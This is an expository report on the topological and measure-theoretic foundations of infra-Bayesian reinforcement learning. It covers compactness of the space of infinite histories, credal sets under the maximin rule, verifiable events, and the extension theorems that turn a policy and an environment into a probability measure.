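# Topological measure theory on infinite histories for learning-theoretic agents

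## Agents, endless interaction and sets of beliefs

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that act, observe what follows and try to collect as much reward as they can. The agent may be a robot, a trading program or an animal, but the theory describes only its sequence of actions and observations. If that sequence never ends, the agent's beliefs about its future are beliefs about infinite sequences. The mathematics for such beliefs is measure theory on a topological space, where a topology specifies, loosely, which points lie near one another. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, relies heavily on this mathematics. In this theory, a hypothesis about the world is a set of probability measures instead of a single one, and the agent rates each course of action by its worst case over the set.

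### Acting and observing

Time runs in steps 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each step the agent picks an action from a finite set and then receives an observation from another finite set. Gelb (2025), in *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, gives the example of a bird in front of three levers. The actions are the levers, and the observations are "seeds" and "no seeds". A finite history is the list of action–observation pairs so far. An infinite history, which Gelb calls a destiny, is an endless list of such pairs.

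A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action after each finite history. "Press lever 1 until it fails twice in a row, then press lever 2 forever" is a policy. Many authors also allow stochastic policies, which give probabilities for the next action, but in this report "policy" on its own means a deterministic rule.

An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation after each finite history and action. The bird's levers might release seeds with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, whatever happened before. But the probabilities can also depend on the entire history. A lever could release a seed with probability 1 if the bird last pressed a different lever, and with probability 0.5 otherwise. An environment need not return to an earlier state or let the agent recover from a mistake.

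### Why the histories are endless

An agent learns if it ends up doing nearly as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start. The shortfall between the two is called regret. Some regret is unavoidable early on, so learning has to be judged over the long run, and any particular stopping time used to define "long" would be arbitrary.

One way to make the claim precise is to keep every interaction finite and let its length grow. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) does this for bandits, which are repeated choices with no lasting state. The learner is given the number of rounds, T, in advance, and its total regret grows roughly like the square root of T, so the regret per round shrinks to zero. Strictly, this gives a different learner for each T. A standard fix is to restart the learner repeatedly, doubling T each time. *Regret Bounds for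 Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) mentions this fix for its own algorithm.

The other way lets one interaction run forever and weights its steps. With a discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1, and rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … between 0 and 1, the normalised discounted utility is

(1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …).

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1, so the total also lies between 0 and 1. Without discounting, the sum could diverge, and two infinite histories would often be impossible to compare. A γ near 1 describes a patient agent, and claims about learning concern the limit as γ approaches 1. Gelb calls the infinite horizon arguably the more realistic assumption for an agent in the open world, as opposed to one that plays repeated games of Go. That seems right, though the bandit results show that learning theory can achieve a lot without it. The same space of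 infinite histories works for every horizon and every discount factor. But this space is uncountable if there are at least two possible actions or two possible observations, by Cantor's diagonal argument, so lists and finite sums no longer suffice.

### Some words from topology and measure theory

Two infinite histories are close when they agree for many initial steps. A set of histories is open if, for each history in it, the set also contains every history close enough to that one. For example, the set of histories in which the observation 1 occurs at least once is open, because if a history's first 1 occurs at step n, every history that agrees with it through step n also contains a 1. The complement, the set of histories in which 1 never occurs, is therefore closed, which means that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points.

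A function is continuous if close inputs give close outputs. Discounted utility is continuous when the rewards depend only on the history so far. For γ = 0.9, the weights of all steps after the first 44 add up to 0.9⁴⁴, just under 0.01. Two histories that agree for 44 steps therefore differ in utility by less than 0.01, whatever happens later.

Compactness is a substitute for finiteness in infinite spaces. In a space with a distance, it means that every sequence has a subsequence that converges to a point of the space. Compactness is useful in decision theory mostly because a continuous real-valued function on a compact space attains a largest and a smallest value. For example, the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 with its endpoints is compact, and its smallest member is 0.4. Without the endpoints, it has no smallest member, because it contains numbers arbitrarily close to 0.4 but not 0.4 itself.

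To assign probabilities, we first choose which events will have one. This collection of events is a σ-algebra if it contains the whole space, the complement of each of its events, and every countable union of its events. For one observation that is either 0 or 1, there are four events: the empty event, "0", "1", and "0 or 1". For infinite sequences, we can't always include every subset, and fair coin flips are already a counterexample. Swapping heads and tails at any one flip should leave all probabilities unchanged, but given the axiom of choice, no assignment of probabilities to all subsets does this while still adding up over countably many disjoint events.

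A probability measure assigns each event in the σ-algebra a number between 0 and 1. The whole space has probability 1, and the probability of a union of countably many disjoint events is the sum of their probabilities. For fair coin flips, the set of sequences that begin with two heads has probability 1/4, and each single infinite sequence has probability 0. The expectation of a function is its average, weighted by the measure. A reward that is 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0 has expectation 0.4.

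### One prior, and what goes wrong with it

A Bayesian agent that does not know its environment starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the environments it considers possible. Gelb works through a small example that goes back to Marcus Hutter. In the first environment, moving left at the start leads to heaven forever and moving right leads to hell forever; in the second, the directions are swapped. If the prior gives these environments probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, the agent initially expects heaven on the left with probability 0.4. If it goes left and finds heaven, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first environment to 1. The prior and the two environments combine into a single environment, called a Bayes mixture, whose predictions change as evidence arrives. The agent can then look for the policy that does best in expectation in that mixture, which in this example is to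 go right.

After one observation, this agent knows which environment it is in but can no longer affect what happens. Because hell is a trap, no policy does well in both environments. Learning theorists therefore ask for guarantees only over learnable classes of environments. A class is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret tends to zero in every environment in the class as γ approaches 1.

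Traps are a problem even when the true hypothesis is in the prior, but Kosoy and Appel worry more about the case where it is missing. Suppose an agent assumes that a series of coin flips has one fixed bias, with every bias equally likely. After k heads in n flips, it assigns probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next flip. If the flips come as one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the forecast never converges. It is near 2/3 at the end of each long run of heads, just before a run of tails twice as long. More data doesn't help because no hypothesis in the prior resembles the actual sequence.

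Appel and Kosoy argue that a real agent in the physical world would always be in that position, because an exact description of the world has an astronomically large number of states and the world's computational complexity is far beyond that of any agent inside it. Kosoy and Pathak add an argument from games that doesn't depend on physics. Suppose Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy lies in some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may itself fall outside it. So if Alice's strategy lies in the class, Bob's may have to lie outside it, which would make Alice's assumption about Bob false. Finding a natural class that avoids this is the "grain of truth" problem, which they describe as still open.

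The usual remedy is to assume nothing about the environment and to compete with the best strategy in a given collection. This agnostic approach works well for some prediction tasks. Kosoy and Pathak report that in reinforcement learning it usually needs more data than any agent could gather, and that good bounds exist only for very simple problems.

Kosoy and Appel change the hypotheses instead. Each hypothesis describes the environment only in part. For example, "every even-numbered observation comes from a fair coin" leaves the odd-numbered observations unspecified. Mathematically, a hypothesis is the set of all probability measures that fit its description. The true measure only has to lie in one of these sets, and it can lie in several. This is a weaker form of the old assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses. The set of all measures always contains the truth but gives the agent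 no information about it, so the approach is useful only if some informative set also contains the truth.

### Credal sets and the maximin rule

A credal set is a nonempty, closed, convex set of probability measures. Convex means that the set contains every weighted average of any two of its members. The idea is much older than its use for learning agents. The philosopher Isaac Levi named credal sets, and Peter Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability around them. Outside infra-Bayesianism, *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) uses them to model how the source of training data varies from one data set to the next.

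*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives an example from city traffic. Residents of one neighbourhood make a steady number of leisure trips on average, some to the beach and some to the cinema, and the split depends on the weather, the films showing and the traffic lights themselves. A planner can learn the average total, but there may be no stable probability for the split. The corresponding credal set contains every distribution of trips with the right average total.

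An agent needs a decision rule to act on a credal set. Under the maximin rule, it scores each option by its lowest expected reward over the set and picks the option with the highest score. Kosoy illustrates this with the Ellsberg paradox. Urn I holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and urn II holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a chosen urn has a chosen colour. People usually value red and black equally within each urn but pay less for bets on urn II. No single prior can reproduce this, because the values of the red and black bets on an urn would add up to $100, so equal values would have to be $50 for both urns. If the credal set instead allows any chance of red from urn II between 0.4 and 0.6, the lowest chance of winning is 0.4 for either colour. Under maximin, each bet on urn II is then worth $40, while each bet on urn I is worth $50.

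For this rule, we can require the set to be convex and closed without loss of generality. The expectation under an average of two measures lies between their expectations, so adding averages never lowers the worst case. If expectations vary continuously with the measure, adding limits of measures in the set does not lower the worst case either, and it ensures that some member attains it. The topology on measures determines which limits are added, so the theory's first definition already depends on that topology.

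Oddly, an agent that follows the maximin rule can do better by tossing a coin. If it bets on red from urn II when a fair coin lands heads and on black when it lands tails, its chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains. The mixed bet is therefore worth $50, while a bet on either colour alone is worth $40. This benefit requires that the urn's contents cannot depend on how the coin lands. Kosoy notes that the deterministic theory can include randomisation if each such mixture is counted as a separate action.

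Credal sets can be used with decision rules other than maximin. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) concentrates on maximality, which discards an option only if some other option has a higher expectation under every measure in the set. Maximality does not decide between red and black from urn II. The main argument for maximin is that it guarantees the agent an expected reward of at least the score of the option it chose, provided the true measure lies in the set. A rule that scored options by their best case would give no such guarantee. The adversary is a way of calculating the worst case, and the agent need not believe that anyone is out to harm it. Kosoy takes the adversary to represent aversion to Knightian uncertainty, the part of uncertainty that is hard to express as probabilities.

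The agent measures its regret against the best worst-case value, which Kosoy concedes is a weaker standard than those usual in bandit theory. However, Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret on every hypothesis earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. In an early experiment, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first proof of concept, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no lasting state. They found that it had lower worst-case regret than classical agents. Their agent's beliefs are infradistributions, which generalise credal sets by attaching to each measure a number that represents utility already secured.

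### A running example

Let the agent have two actions, 0 and 1, and two observations, also 0 and 1. The reward at each step equals the observation, and γ = 0.9. At every step the environment may set the chance of observing 1 anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and its choice may depend on the whole history and on the latest action.

Whatever the agent does, the expected reward at each step is at least 0.4. The weights 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on add up to 1, so the expected utility is also at least 0.4. An environment that always sets the chance to 0.4 gives exactly 0.4. The worst-case normalised discounted utility is therefore 0.4 for every policy, so all policies are equally good under the maximin rule. Worst-case utility can differ between policies only when the utility or the limits on the environment depend on the actions.

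An environment that chooses a chance between 0.4 and 0.6 at every step differs from one that picks a single chance in that range at the start and keeps it forever. The worst case for discounted utility is 0.4 in both, but the two sets of measures differ, and some other utilities have different worst cases. Suppose the agent receives 1 if its first two observations are equal and 0 otherwise. With a fixed chance q, the probability of a match is q² + (1 − q)², which is at least 0.5. If the environment can choose again after the first observation, it can make whatever has just appeared the less likely outcome, which lowers the probability of a match to 0.4. The agent can also use past observations to estimate a fixed chance, but if the environment chooses freely at each step, even a thousand observations don't narrow the interval for the next one.

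If the environment could choose only chances strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent's best guarantee would still be 0.4, but no environment would attain it. Closed sets are a convenience here, since a minimum is easier to handle than a bound that nothing attains. Calling histories close when they agree for a long time is a more substantive choice. For example, an agent that cares only whether a 1 ever occurs has a discontinuous utility, because a history of zeros is close to histories with a very late 1, yet the utility jumps from 0 to 1. Any theorem restricted to continuous utilities excludes this agent. The theorems of infra-Bayesianism have many such conditions on spaces, sets of measures and utilities. Which of them are assumptions about agents, and which are needed only for the proofs?

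## Infinite histories as a compact space

In the running example, there are two actions and two observations, so each step of a history is one of four action–observation pairs, and there are 4ⁿ histories of length n. The finite histories of all lengths form a tree in which every node has four branches. An infinite history is an infinite path from the root of this tree. The definitions below work for any finite sets of actions and observations. Most of what follows depends on which sets of paths count as open.

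### The product topology

A cylinder set is the set of all infinite histories that begin with a given finite history. In the picture, it is the set of all paths through one node. In the product topology, a set is open if it is a union of any number of cylinder sets. This makes precise the earlier definition in terms of close histories.

The product topology gets its name from a more general construction. The space of histories is a product of infinitely many copies of the set of pairs, one for each step, and every subset of each copy is open. The basic open sets of the product restrict only finitely many steps. For example, "the observation at step 3 is 1 and the action at step 7 is 0" restricts two steps. Like every basic open set, this one is a union of cylinder sets, here of length 8 (steps 0 to 7), so both constructions give the same open sets. Other open sets can depend on infinitely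 many steps. The set "a 1 appears at some step" is open, but no finite list of steps determines membership for every history.

Basic open sets in the product topology restrict only finitely many steps because an agent only ever sees a finite history. In this respect the topology is an assumption about agents. If basic open sets could restrict every step at once, as in the box topology, each set containing a single infinite history would be open, and so would every other set. Every question about the infinite future would then look like one that the agent could settle.

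### Measuring the distance between histories

Two histories that agree on exactly their first t steps are at distance γᵗ, and every history is at distance 0 from itself. For r at most 1, let n be the smallest whole number with γⁿ < r. The open ball of radius r around a history h then consists of the histories that agree with h on at least the first n steps, so it is a cylinder set. For γ = 0.9 and r = 0.5, n is 7, because 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. Conversely, for n at least 1, the histories that share h's first n steps form the open ball of radius γⁿ⁻¹ around h.

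If g agrees with h for five steps and h agrees with k for eight, then g agrees with k for at least five. In general, the distance from g to k is at most the larger of the distances from g to h and from h to k. So, unlike in ordinary space, every history in a ball is a centre of that ball, and any two balls are either disjoint or nested one inside the other.

With γ = 0.5, the ball of radius 0.5 is a cylinder set of length 2 instead of 7. The balls as a whole are still the cylinder sets, so every γ gives the same open sets, convergent sequences and continuous functions. The γ in the distance therefore need not equal the agent's discount factor. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* also fixes the topology but not the metric. It works with compact Polish spaces, whose topology comes from some compact metric. The value of γ does affect which functions have Lipschitz constant 1, and therefore the numerical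 distances between beliefs.

Cylinder sets are also closed. For example, the complement of the cylinder set of any one of the 64 finite histories of length 3 is the union of the other 63 cylinder sets, which is open. A set that is both open and closed is called clopen, and its indicator function, which is 1 on the set and 0 elsewhere, is continuous. By contrast, the only clopen subsets of the real line are the empty set and the whole line. With one action and two observations, the space of histories is essentially the Cantor space, which the entry *Cantor space* in nLab, an online mathematics reference, describes as a product of countably many copies of {0, 1}. The running example gives the same topological space, because two binary digits can encode each of the four pairs.

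### Why the space is compact

In any infinite sequence of infinite histories, infinitely many terms share the same first pair, because only four first pairs are possible. We fix one such pair and keep only the terms that begin with it. Infinitely many of these share the same second pair, so we fix one such second pair and repeat the process for every later step.

The chosen pairs form an infinite history h. For each n, infinitely many terms of the original sequence agree with h for the first n steps. We can therefore pick a term that agrees with h for one step, then a later term that agrees for two, and so on. The nth term picked is at distance at most γⁿ from h, so the subsequence converges to h. Every sequence has a convergent subsequence, so the space is compact.

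The limit of a sequence of histories can lack a property that every history in the sequence has. Let the nth history have observation 1 at step n, observation 0 at every other step, and action 0 throughout. Each of these histories contains a 1, but they converge to the history in which every action and observation is 0.

The standard shorter proof uses Tychonoff's theorem, by which any product of compact spaces is compact in the product topology. Each copy of the set of pairs is finite and therefore compact, so the space of infinite histories is compact. In full generality, the theorem is equivalent to the axiom of choice. The tree argument doesn't need that axiom, because we can list the four pairs in a fixed order and always take the first one that works. So nothing about the agent depends on the axiom here.

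Compactness also implies that if a yes-or-no question about the history is eventually settled on every history, then some fixed number of steps is enough to settle it on all of them. Suppose no number is enough. Then for every n there is a history hₙ whose first n steps leave the question open. By compactness, some subsequence converges to a history h, and the question is settled along h after some number of steps m. But histories far enough along the subsequence agree with h for those m steps, so their first m steps settle it too, which is a contradiction. It follows that the clopen sets are exactly the finite unions of cylinder sets.

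### Infinitely many observations

Compactness fails if the observation can be any whole number and every set of observations is open. In a sequence of histories whose first observations are 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, any two histories differ at the first step, so they are at distance 1 from each other, whatever γ is. No subsequence can converge, because the terms of a convergent sequence must get close to one another. The tree argument fails at its first choice, because infinitely many terms can spread over infinitely many branches with only one on each.

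There may also be no deadline that works for every history. Suppose the first observation, at step 0, is a number k, and the question is whether the observation at step k + 1 is 0. The agent always gets an answer, but no fixed number of steps is enough for every k. A continuous function also may not have a largest value. A utility of k/(k + 1) is continuous because it depends only on the first observation, and it gets arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it. If the agent chooses k itself, it has no best action, because k + 1 is always better.

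Assuming finiteness therefore restricts the agent's sensors and actuators, though usually only mildly. A camera with a fixed number of pixels and brightness levels satisfies the assumption, but a channel that delivers messages of unlimited length does not. Real-valued observations need a different treatment because nearby readings should count as close.

### Which events an agent can verify

A probability measure assigns probabilities to the events in a σ-algebra, usually the Borel σ-algebra, which is the smallest one that contains every cylinder set. There are countably many finite histories, so every open set is a countable union of cylinder sets and belongs to this σ-algebra, as does every closed set. Countable unions, intersections and complements of these sets produce much more complicated events. The philosophy paper *Deceptive Credences* (2020) uses this construction for infinite sequences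 of coin flips. One of its hypotheses is that the relative frequency of 1s stays above 0.5 after some finite number of flips.

In *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology*, Schulte and Juhl (1996) build on work by the philosopher Kevin Kelly to explain what an event's place in this hierarchy means for an inquirer. They call a hypothesis verifiable with certainty if, whenever it is true, some finite set of observations entails it, and refutable with certainty if, whenever it is false, some finite set of observations entails that it is false. The verifiable hypotheses are exactly the open sets, because a finite history entails a hypothesis when the history's cylinder set lies inside the hypothesis. Taking complements shows that the refutable hypotheses are exactly the closed sets. A hypothesis that is both verifiable and refutable is decidable, so the decidable hypotheses are the clopen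 sets.

There are 4¹¹ = 4,194,304 finite histories covering the eleven steps from 0 to 10. The event "the agent observes a 1 by step 10" is the union of the cylinder sets of all but the 2,048 histories in which no observation is 1, so it is clopen. The agent knows whether the event has occurred after step 10 at the latest.

The event "a 1 ever appears" is open, but it isn't closed, because histories whose first 1 comes later and later converge to a history with no 1s. The agent will know as soon as a 1 appears, but if none ever does, it will never be able to rule out a 1 at the next step. Schulte and Juhl's version is "some swan is not white", which can be verified by a single black swan but not refuted by any number of white ones.

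The event "1 appears infinitely often" is neither open nor closed. After any finite history, the remaining observations could all be 1 or all be 0, so no finite history entails the event or its negation. It is still a Borel event because it is the intersection, over all steps N, of the open events "a 1 appears after step N". Schulte and Juhl use the corresponding example of whether there are finitely or infinitely many kinds of elementary particle, given yearly reports on whether physicists have found a new one.

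An agent might accept less than certainty. Schulte and Juhl call a hypothesis decidable in the limit if some method guesses "true" or "false" after each observation and always reaches a point after which every guess is correct, though the agent may never know it has reached that point. "A 1 ever appears" is decidable in the limit, because the method can guess "false" until it sees a 1 and "true" from then on.

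But "1 appears infinitely often" fails even this weaker test. Given any method, let the environment produce zeros until the method guesses "false", then produce a single 1, and repeat. If the method eventually stops guessing "false", the zeros continue forever and its answer is wrong. Otherwise, there are infinitely many 1s, and the method guesses "false" infinitely often.

An agent can still assign probability 1 to such an event. In the running example, each observation is 1 with probability at least 0.4, so n zeros in a row have probability at most 0.6ⁿ. Infinitely many 1s therefore appear with probability 1 under every environment that the hypothesis permits. This certainty comes entirely from the hypothesis, because no finite history could establish it.

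The open sets are the verifiable ones whether or not the space is compact. Schulte and Juhl encode observations as arbitrary natural numbers, which gives a non-compact space, and their theorems still hold. *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* adopts the same principle for samples in general, that the topology on the sample space should reflect what an inquirer can verify about the sample. Calling a set of histories open is therefore a claim about what an agent could find out, and compactness adds the uniform deadline.

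### The space of policies

A deterministic policy assigns one action to each of the countably many finite histories, so the set of policies is a product of countably many copies of the finite set of actions. If we list the finite histories in some order, a policy becomes an infinite sequence of actions, one for each history. The tree argument then applies as before, so the space of policies is compact.

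We can again use γᵗ as the distance between two policies, where t is now the length of the shortest finite history after which they choose different actions. A sequence of policies converges to π if, for each finite history, all policies from some point in the sequence onwards choose the same action as π. That point may depend on the history. For example, the policies "choose 0 until step n, then 1 forever" converge to "choose 0 forever" as n grows.

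*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* also uses Tychonoff's theorem to prove that the space of stochastic policies is compact. This space is a product with one copy of the set of probability distributions over actions for each finite history. Each copy is infinite but still compact, because it is a closed, bounded subset of a finite-dimensional space. The accompanying *proof section to an introduction to reinforcement learning* notes that the space has a metric because it is a countable product of metric spaces. A sequence of policies converges in this space when, over any finite horizon, the action probabilities after each finite history get arbitrarily close to those of the limit.

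This description is partly redundant. If a policy starts with action 0, its instructions for histories that start with action 1 are never used. In the running example, there are 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 finite histories at which the agent might choose one of its first three actions, which gives 2²¹ = 2,097,152 possible tables of instructions. But a deterministic policy can reach only 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 of these histories, so there are only 2⁷ = 128 different ways to behave.

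Many infra-Bayesian texts therefore define a policy only on the histories that it can reach. A later post in Gelb's 2025 series did this but incorrectly described the set of such policies as a subset of the product above. Each member of the product has an action for every finite history, so a partly defined policy is not a member. A reader questioned the description in the comments, and the error was acknowledged in a reply.

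The reply offered two repairs. The first is to take a quotient that treats two complete tables as the same policy when they agree on every history they can reach. The second is to add an "undefined" symbol to the set of actions and form the product again. The partly defined policies are then the members of this larger product that have the symbol at exactly the histories they cannot reach. Whether a member meets this condition at a given history depends only on its entries for that history and its finitely many prefixes, so the condition at each history defines a clopen set. The intersection of these sets is closed in the compact product, so it is compact. Both repairs give the same topology, because replacing unreachable entries with the symbol is a continuous map from the compact space of complete tables onto this closed set.

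A deterministic policy fixes its own past actions, so the observations alone determine which history it has reached. We can therefore describe a partly defined policy more simply, as a rule that assigns an action to every finite sequence of observations. The space of these rules is again a product, with fewer copies of the action set. Complete tables remain useful for an agent whose hardware sometimes carries out a different action from the one it chose, since that agent can reach histories that its own policy would never produce.

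## From a policy and an environment to a probability measure

If we multiply the one-step probabilities of a policy and an environment along a finite history, we get the probability that the interaction begins with that history, which is the probability of its cylinder set.

### Probabilities of cylinder sets

Let π(a | h) be the probability that the policy chooses action a after the finite history h, and let μ(o | h, a) be the probability that the environment then produces observation o. The history a₀o₀a₁o₁ has probability

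π(a₀) · μ(o₀ | a₀) · π(a₁ | a₀o₀) · μ(o₁ | a₀o₀, a₁),

and longer histories have more factors of the same two kinds. The *proof section to an introduction to reinforcement learning* uses this formula for stochastic policies. With a deterministic policy, each factor from the policy is 1 if the policy chooses that action and 0 otherwise.

Take an environment that stays within the limits of the running example. At step 0, it produces a 1 with probability 0.5. At every later step, the chance of a 1 is 0.6 if the agent repeats its previous action and 0.4 if it switches. The policy starts with action 0, repeats its action after a 1 and switches after a 0. Four histories of length 2 are possible:

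| Step 0 | Step 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| action 0, observation 1 | action 0, observation 1 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 |
| action 0, observation 1 | action 0, observation 0 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 |
| action 0, observation 0 | action 1, observation 1 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 |
| action 0, observation 0 | action 1, observation 0 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 |

The other twelve contradict the policy, so they have probability 0. The two observations match with probability 0.6. If the agent always chose action 0 instead, they would match with probability 0.5.

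The first two rows add up to 0.5, the probability that the history begins with action 0 and observation 1. In general, the probability of a cylinder set is the sum of the probabilities of its one-step extensions, because the one-step probabilities add up to 1. We call an assignment of non-negative numbers to cylinder sets consistent if it has this property and assigns 1 to the whole space.

### Why there is exactly one measure

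If two measures agree on every cylinder set, they agree on the whole Borel σ-algebra. This follows from the π-λ theorem. Any two cylinder sets are disjoint or nested, so their intersection is empty or a cylinder set. The events on which the measures agree include the whole space and are closed under complements and countable disjoint unions. The probabilities of finite histories therefore determine the probability of every Borel event, including "1 appears infinitely often", which no finite history can settle. The lecture notes *Building Infinite Processes from Finite-Dimensional Distributions* use the same theorem to prove uniqueness for random processes in general.

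To show that a measure exists, we first extend a consistent assignment to the clopen sets. Every clopen set is a finite union of cylinder sets. We can split the shorter ones until they all have the same length n. Distinct cylinder sets of the same length are disjoint, so we define the probability of the clopen set as the sum of their probabilities. The assignment is consistent, so a larger n gives the same total. We can use the same n for two disjoint clopen sets, so the probability of their union is the sum of their probabilities.

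A measure must also satisfy this rule for countably many disjoint sets, and compactness reduces this case to the finite one. Let a clopen set A be the union of disjoint clopen sets A₁, A₂, A₃, …, and suppose that infinitely many of them are nonempty. Pick one history from each nonempty set. By compactness, some subsequence of these histories converges to a history h, which lies in A because A is closed. So h lies in some Aₖ. Since Aₖ is open, it contains all histories far enough along the subsequence. But the sets are disjoint and each history came from a different one, so Aₖ contains at most one of them, a contradiction. So only finitely many of the sets are nonempty, and the infinite sum has only finitely many nonzero terms.

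Carathéodory's extension theorem then extends the assignment to a measure on the whole Borel σ-algebra. To find an event's probability, we cover the event with countably many cylinder sets, add up their probabilities and take the greatest lower bound over all such covers. In the example, the event that no 1 ever appears has probability 0, because for every n the cylinder sets of the histories with n zeros cover it and, as before, have total probability at most 0.6ⁿ.

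The argument applies to any consistent assignment, but it can fail at the first step when there are infinitely many possible observations. For example, suppose each finite set of whole numbers has probability 0 and each set with a finite complement has probability 1. This rule is additive for finitely many disjoint sets but not for infinitely many, because the set of all whole numbers has probability 1 while the probabilities of the individual numbers sum to 0.

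### The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem

Infinite observation sets cause no such trouble if every one-step rule is a kernel, a measurable map from the past to probability measures on what comes next. This follows from a theorem that Cassius Ionescu-Tulcea published in 1949. Let X₀, X₁, … be any sets with σ-algebras, and for each n let a kernel give the distribution of xₙ₊₁ given x₀, …, xₙ. Then for each starting point x₀ there is exactly one probability measure on the infinite sequences x₁, x₂, … whose distribution over the first n terms, for every n, comes from applying the first n kernels in turn. This measure depends measurably on x₀.

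For an agent, each kernel combines the policy's choice of an action with the environment's response. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025) applies the theorem to numerical optimisation in the same way, with one kernel for the algorithm's next query and another for the value it receives. If the kernels don't depend on the past, the result is a sequence of independent observations, and if they depend only on the latest state, it is a Markov chain, as *The Statistical Compass* (2026) points out.

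*A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (Marion, 2025) gives a proof of the theorem checked by the proof assistant Lean. The kernels assign a probability to every event that depends on only finitely many steps. By Carathéodory's theorem, these probabilities extend to a measure on infinite histories if, whenever such events A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ A₃ ⊇ … have empty intersection, their probabilities tend to 0.

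Suppose instead that all of these probabilities are at least some ε > 0. The probability of Aₙ is the average, over x₁, of its conditional probability given x₁. As n grows, these conditional probabilities decrease to a limit, and the average of the limit is still at least ε. So the limit is at least ε for some x₁, and every Aₙ has conditional probability at least ε given this x₁. The same argument yields an x₂, then an x₃, and so on. Each Aₙ depends on finitely many steps, so once we have chosen those steps, its conditional probability is either 0 or 1. Since it is at least ε, it must be 1, and the chosen sequence lies in Aₙ. This holds for every n, so the events have a sequence in common, contrary to the assumption.

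The proof resembles the tree argument for compactness, except that we choose a next observation that keeps every event sufficiently probable, rather than a branch that still contains infinitely many histories. But it requires no notion of nearby observations, and Marion stresses that the theorem places no restriction on the spaces. An agent can therefore have beliefs about an infinite future without a topology. Marion's version also gives a distribution over continuations after every finite history, including those with probability zero.

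### Starting from finite-horizon distributions

Sometimes a hypothesis gives only the distribution of the first observation, the distribution of the first two, and so on. These distributions are consistent if ignoring the last observation in one of them always gives the previous distribution. With finite alphabets, we can recover the one-step probabilities by dividing the probability of a history by the probability of the same history without its last observation. With real-valued observations, every history may have probability 0, so we can't divide.

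Kolmogorov's extension theorem guarantees a measure on infinite sequences if each observation space is standard Borel, which means that its events are the Borel sets of some complete metric space with a countable dense subset. *Building Infinite Processes from Finite-Dimensional Distributions* proves this by writing each new observation as a function of the earlier ones and an independent random number between 0 and 1. Such a function exists because the observation space is standard Borel. Another proof generalises the compactness argument above by using what *The Kolmogorov extension theorem* calls a compact class, a collection of sets in which a countable subcollection has a common point whenever each of its finite subcollections does.

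In *On the Introduction of Measures in Infinite Product Sets*, Sparre Andersen and Jessen (1948) found a counterexample for spaces without such a condition. Joseph Doob and Sparre Andersen had each published an incomplete proof that no condition was necessary. The counterexample divides a circle of length 1 into countably many pieces that are rotations of one another and too irregular to have a length. The possible observations at each step are the points of the circle outside one piece, and every piece is excluded at some step.

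Now let every observation equal the same point, chosen uniformly at random from the circle. Over any finite horizon, only finitely many pieces are excluded. Infinitely many disjoint rotated copies of their union fit on the circle, so the union contains no set of positive length. The remaining points therefore have outer measure 1, meaning that no countable collection of intervals with total length below 1 covers them. This is enough to define a consistent distribution for each finite horizon.

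But over the infinite future, every point belongs to some piece that is excluded at some step, so no infinite history can repeat the same observation forever. Yet for every n, the distributions make the first n observations equal with probability 1. The events "the first n observations are not all equal" therefore each have probability 0, but together they cover the whole space, so no countably additive extension exists. Sparre Andersen and Jessen note that their example also shows that conditional probability measures need not exist. If they did, the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem would supply the missing measure. The lecture notes *Building Infinite Processes from Regular Conditional Probability Distributions* therefore describe the two theorems as alternatives, one with assumptions about the space and the other about the distributions.

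An agent that follows a policy in an environment always has the kernels, so the regularity condition is only a convenience, useful when someone states a hypothesis as a list of distributions.

### Environments as consistent families

An environment assigns a measure on infinite histories to each policy. When we have these measures but not the environment, infra-Bayesian texts use partial policies, which may stop specifying actions after some histories. The outcomes of a partial policy are the finite histories at which it stops and the infinite histories along which it never stops. For example, if there are two possible observations, "choose action 0 once, then stop" has two outcomes, one for each observation.

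When one partial policy extends another, each outcome of the longer policy begins with exactly one outcome of the shorter policy. Truncation replaces the longer outcome with that shorter one. A family of outcome distributions, one for each partial policy, is consistent if truncation always turns the longer policy's distribution into the shorter policy's. Every environment produces a consistent family. In the table above, truncation adds the probabilities 0.30 and 0.20 to get 0.5.

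Conversely, every consistent family comes from an environment. For a finite history h, consider the partial policy that takes h's actions for as long as the observations match h and has no other instructions. One of its outcomes is h, and we call the probability of this outcome ν(h). If we add the instruction to take action a at h, the histories hao, one for each observation o, replace h as outcomes. Consistency then requires that the ν(hao) add up to ν(h).

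If ν(h) is positive, we let the environment produce o after h and a with probability ν(hao)/ν(h). If ν(h) is 0, we can choose any probabilities. When we multiply these ratios along a history h, each denominator cancels the numerator before it, so the product is ν(h). Any partial policy that follows h's actions extends the one we used to define ν(h), so it also gives probability ν(h) to outcomes that begin with h. The environment and the family therefore give the same probability to every cylinder set and, by uniqueness, to every event. The family determines the environment except after histories that no policy can reach with positive probability.

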